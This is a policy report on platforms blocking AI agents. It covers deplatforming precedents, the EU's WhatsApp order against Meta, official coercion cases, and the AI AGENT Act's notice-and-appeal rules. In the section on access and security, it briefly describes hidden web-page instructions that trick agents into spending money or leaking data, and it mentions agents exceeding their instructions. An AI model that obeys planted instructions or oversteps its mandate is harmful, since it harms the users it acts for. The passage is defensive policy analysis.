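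| Case | Who decided | Rule they cited | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks' hosting | Amazon | Customers must control the rights to their content and cause no injury | None announced |
| WikiLeaks' donations | PayPal, Visa and Mastercard | Bans on illegal activity and other breaches of their rules | A lawsuit in Iceland, successful in 2013 |
| Daily Stormer | Cloudflare's chief executive | Cloudflare may drop any customer | None announced |
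| Steam | Valve, under pressure from processors | Processors' standards, including Mastercard's rule on its brand | Valve objected to the processors and failed |
| itch.io | itch.io, under pressure from processors | Processors' content requirements | None before the removal; a review afterwards |

Within about ten days, itch.io began listing free adult games again while it looked for new payment processors, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025). Paid games were to return more slowly. Operators of AI agents could face the same kind of rule. If a card network decided that a type of shopping agent might harm its brand, banks could refuse that agent's payments without anyone showing that the agent had done harm.

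### Platforms with agents of their own

Some companies that decide which agents to admit also make agents. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that Amazon is developing Buy for Me, an agent that shops on other merchants' sites, while trying to keep Perplexity's agent out of its own shop. The firm thinks each position may be defensible alone, but together they show Amazon trying to control the layer of agents between shops and customers.

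Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, explain why large platforms want to control that layer. A general assistant could eventually handle most of what a person does online, and whoever runs it could steer purchases towards their own products or their advertisers'. The assistant also learns its user's habits, which makes it hard to replace. Platforms start with an advantage because they already have the users and their data. An independent agent that compares prices across shops threatens that advantage, so a platform may want to block it even if it is safe.

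The European Commission has taken this concern furthest, in a case about WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp, leaving only its own assistant, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

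On 9 June, almost eight months after the ban, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Meta can face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The order is temporary, and the Commission has found only that Meta appears at first sight to have abused a dominant position. Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press).

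Meta also argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The Commission rejected this, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. WhatsApp users only send messages to these assistants, so the case provides little evidence about an agent that logs in to a bank account and moves money, where the security argument is much stronger.

American antitrust law helps rivals less. In *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 case about access to a telephone network, the Supreme Court held that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues therefore doubt that ordinary antitrust cases will open platforms to agents. They think consumer protection law may do more against secret blocking, such as when a platform sells subscriptions without telling customers that it slows down their agents.

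### The security defence

A platform can have good reasons to trust its own agent more than a rival's. The platform can read its own agent's logs, restrict its actions and switch it off. An outside agent may use a customer's password and run software the platform has never seen. It may also reduce the accuracy of systems that detect fraud by comparing an account's activity with its owner's usual behaviour.

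Outside agents can also affect people who never agreed to use them. For example, an agent that summarises someone's messages reads what their friends wrote. Agents can also be expensive to serve. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for the same request.

A platform can address these concerns without permanently excluding rivals. If it is worried about passwords, it can offer agents a separate login with fewer powers, and if it is worried about traffic, it can set a limit or charge for the extra load. Its security argument is more convincing if it publishes the standard an agent has to meet, applies it to its own agent and admits rivals that pass, and less convincing if no rival could ever qualify. FBT Gibbons advises companies to record whether safety or competition is the main reason for each restriction, because describing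 a competitive decision as purely protective creates a legal risk.

### Pressure from officials

Officials sometimes ask private companies to do what the officials could not lawfully order. The US Constitution limits how far the government can suppress speech, but it doesn't stop a card network from dropping a customer. An official who persuades the network to do so may therefore suppress the customer's speech without a trial.

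In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified ads site, because he believed it promoted prostitution and sex trafficking. He had sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost in 2009. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard as sheriff, demanded that they stop serving Backpage, and hinted that they might otherwise be liable for money laundering. Both companies did so within days.

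In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ruled that Dart had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and ordered him to stop his threats. The order bound only Dart, so it didn't require the card companies to take Backpage back. Dart's suspicions had some basis. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. But unlike Dart, the federal prosecutors went to court, where a judge supervised the process.

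The Supreme Court decided *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, had accused Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. It claimed she had offered to go easier on Lloyd's, an insurance market, over unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo had also publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. Some of the NRA's insurance had broken state law, so she had a legitimate reason to investigate it.

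The Court ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had unlawfully coerced the companies. It considered how she had worded her requests, her power over the companies, whether they took the requests as threats, and whether she had mentioned consequences. Officials may still criticise a company or try to persuade it. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

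These rulings help only people who can prove an official caused their exclusion. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government can say it was enforcing its own rules, and outsiders may be unable to prove otherwise. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a case about officials' pressure on social media companies, largely because the plaintiffs had not tied that pressure closely enough to the removal of their own posts.

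The rulings protect speech, but much of what agents do is commerce, so if an official asked card networks to drop a type of shopping agent, its maker might have a weaker case than Backpage had. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) gives two other examples of governments relying on private companies. American law enforcement bought flight records from airlines instead of getting warrants, and the Justice Department asked Apple to remove apps it disliked. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents, and co-wrote the paper by Pattison and colleagues.

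### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can challenge a mistaken or unfair exclusion more easily if they know who excluded them and why. A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would require the largest platforms to explain why they refuse an agent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. The June discussion draft, Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers. It sets out these steps for refusing an agent on security or privacy grounds:

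1. The platform files its standards with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which publishes them.
2. When it refuses an agent, it reports the reason to the FTC and tells the agent's provider which standards the agent failed to meet.
3. The provider has 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform can keep the agent out during that time.
4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence doesn't support it.

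The draft's 14-day period was still provisional. A similar process would have helped itch.io's creators, who learned of their removal only after it happened. But the bill covers agents' access to platforms, not what a shop sells.

A common objection to notice is that it helps abusers. If a bank tells a fraudster that it noticed 40 payments of exactly $99, the fraudster's next agent will vary the amounts. Advance notice is even riskier, because the fraudster can empty the account before the bank acts.

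Companies can avoid much of this by blocking first and explaining afterwards. They can name the rule and the affected activity without revealing how they detected the suspected violation, and show the full evidence only to whoever hears the appeal. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) would let platforms suspend an agent before a full review if the danger is immediate, as long as the suspension has a time limit and the platform records its technical reasons.

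Fraudsters can also overload an appeals process. A reseller with 20,000 banned accounts could have an agent write 20,000 appeals, which would take over 3,000 hours to review at ten minutes each. A company could group linked accounts into one appeal or require a deposit that it returns to anyone who wins. The deposit would have to be very low, because it would also deter some honest customers.

### A right to act through an agent

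An appeal is of little use if the rule itself bans every agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that users should have a right to send an agent anywhere they are allowed to go themselves. They argue that the agent only exercises a right its user already has, and compare it to a browser, which most websites let visitors choose.

One reply is that a platform can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, so it should be able to stop them from lending accounts to software. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, while the agent would never have been a customer. This answer works well for a news subscription, but less well for a shop that earns money from advertisements, which agents don't look at. Pattison and colleagues think protecting advertising revenue may not be a legitimate reason to block agents, since the law lets people use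 ad blockers.

Pattison and colleagues would still allow a restriction if it serves its stated purpose, no milder measure would achieve the same thing, and its costs do not outweigh its benefits. For example, a shop whose servers struggle under agents' traffic could limit each agent's requests, but it could not ban all agents if a limit would solve the problem. Platforms could also keep agents out of some places meant for people, such as support groups. In March 2026 Wikipedia banned an agent that had been editing and creating articles. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles because many such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check the site.

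In return, agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for. That would reduce people's privacy, so where they may visit anonymously, an agent could show only that someone has authorised it.

Zhang and Xu make an economic case for a more limited right. Suppose a developer spends $1 million adapting an agent to one platform and expects to earn $3 million there (invented figures). Once the developer has spent the money, the platform can demand $2.5 million of the earnings and threaten to block the agent otherwise. The developer is better off accepting than being blocked, but still loses $500,000 overall. A developer who foresees this won't build the agent, even though it would have been worth more than it cost.

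An unconditional right to use agents would prevent this threat, but an agent's maker would then spend too little on safety, because it would not bear all the harm the agent did to the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu therefore propose "Certified Delegation", under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could refuse one that lacked certification or broke the rules. Zhang and Xu support the proposal with a mathematical model and simulations, which illustrate the argument but don't measure how large either problem is in practice.

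Much would depend on who issues the certificates. Platforms know their own systems best but may use certification to keep out rivals, and a government agency may be too slow to keep up with new agents. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision when the platform competes with the agents it judges. If the tests are too expensive, though, certification could shut out small developers as effectively as a ban.

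### Whether a right of access weakens security

Forcing a platform to admit agents gives attackers more ways to attack it. It has to build and maintain an interface that can place orders or change account settings, and any flaw in that interface could affect millions of customers. Legitimate agents can also be dangerous, because a malicious web page may contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into spending money or revealing private data. Davis Wright Tremaine's open questions about the AI AGENT Act include whether it would make platforms more exposed to attack and who pays when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

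The bill's main safeguard is that only agents whose providers have registered with the FTC could use the interface. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says this would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Under the June draft, providers could register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate them. The draft leaves unclear whether an agent could use platforms during that time. If it could, a fraudster might use them and disappear before being evaluated.

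The technology for checking agents is also immature. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did something, which makes it hard to prove that an agent was disloyal to its user. She also notes that a 2026 Supreme Court ruling lets the president dismiss FTC commissioners, so the agency is less independent than Senator Warner's bill may assume. An official who wanted to exclude an agent could press the FTC to remove its provider from the register, and every large platform could then refuse the agent.

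Agents that a platform keeps out of its official interface may still get in unrecognised through a user's browser. A separate entrance for agents would let the platform see which agent is acting and revoke its access without closing the user's account. It would improve security if most agents used it instead of browsers, but would add a new point of attack if they kept using both.

The danger also depends on what the agent is allowed to do once inside. Zhang and Xu recommend light checks for agents that only compare products, and much stricter checks for agents that make payments or send messages.
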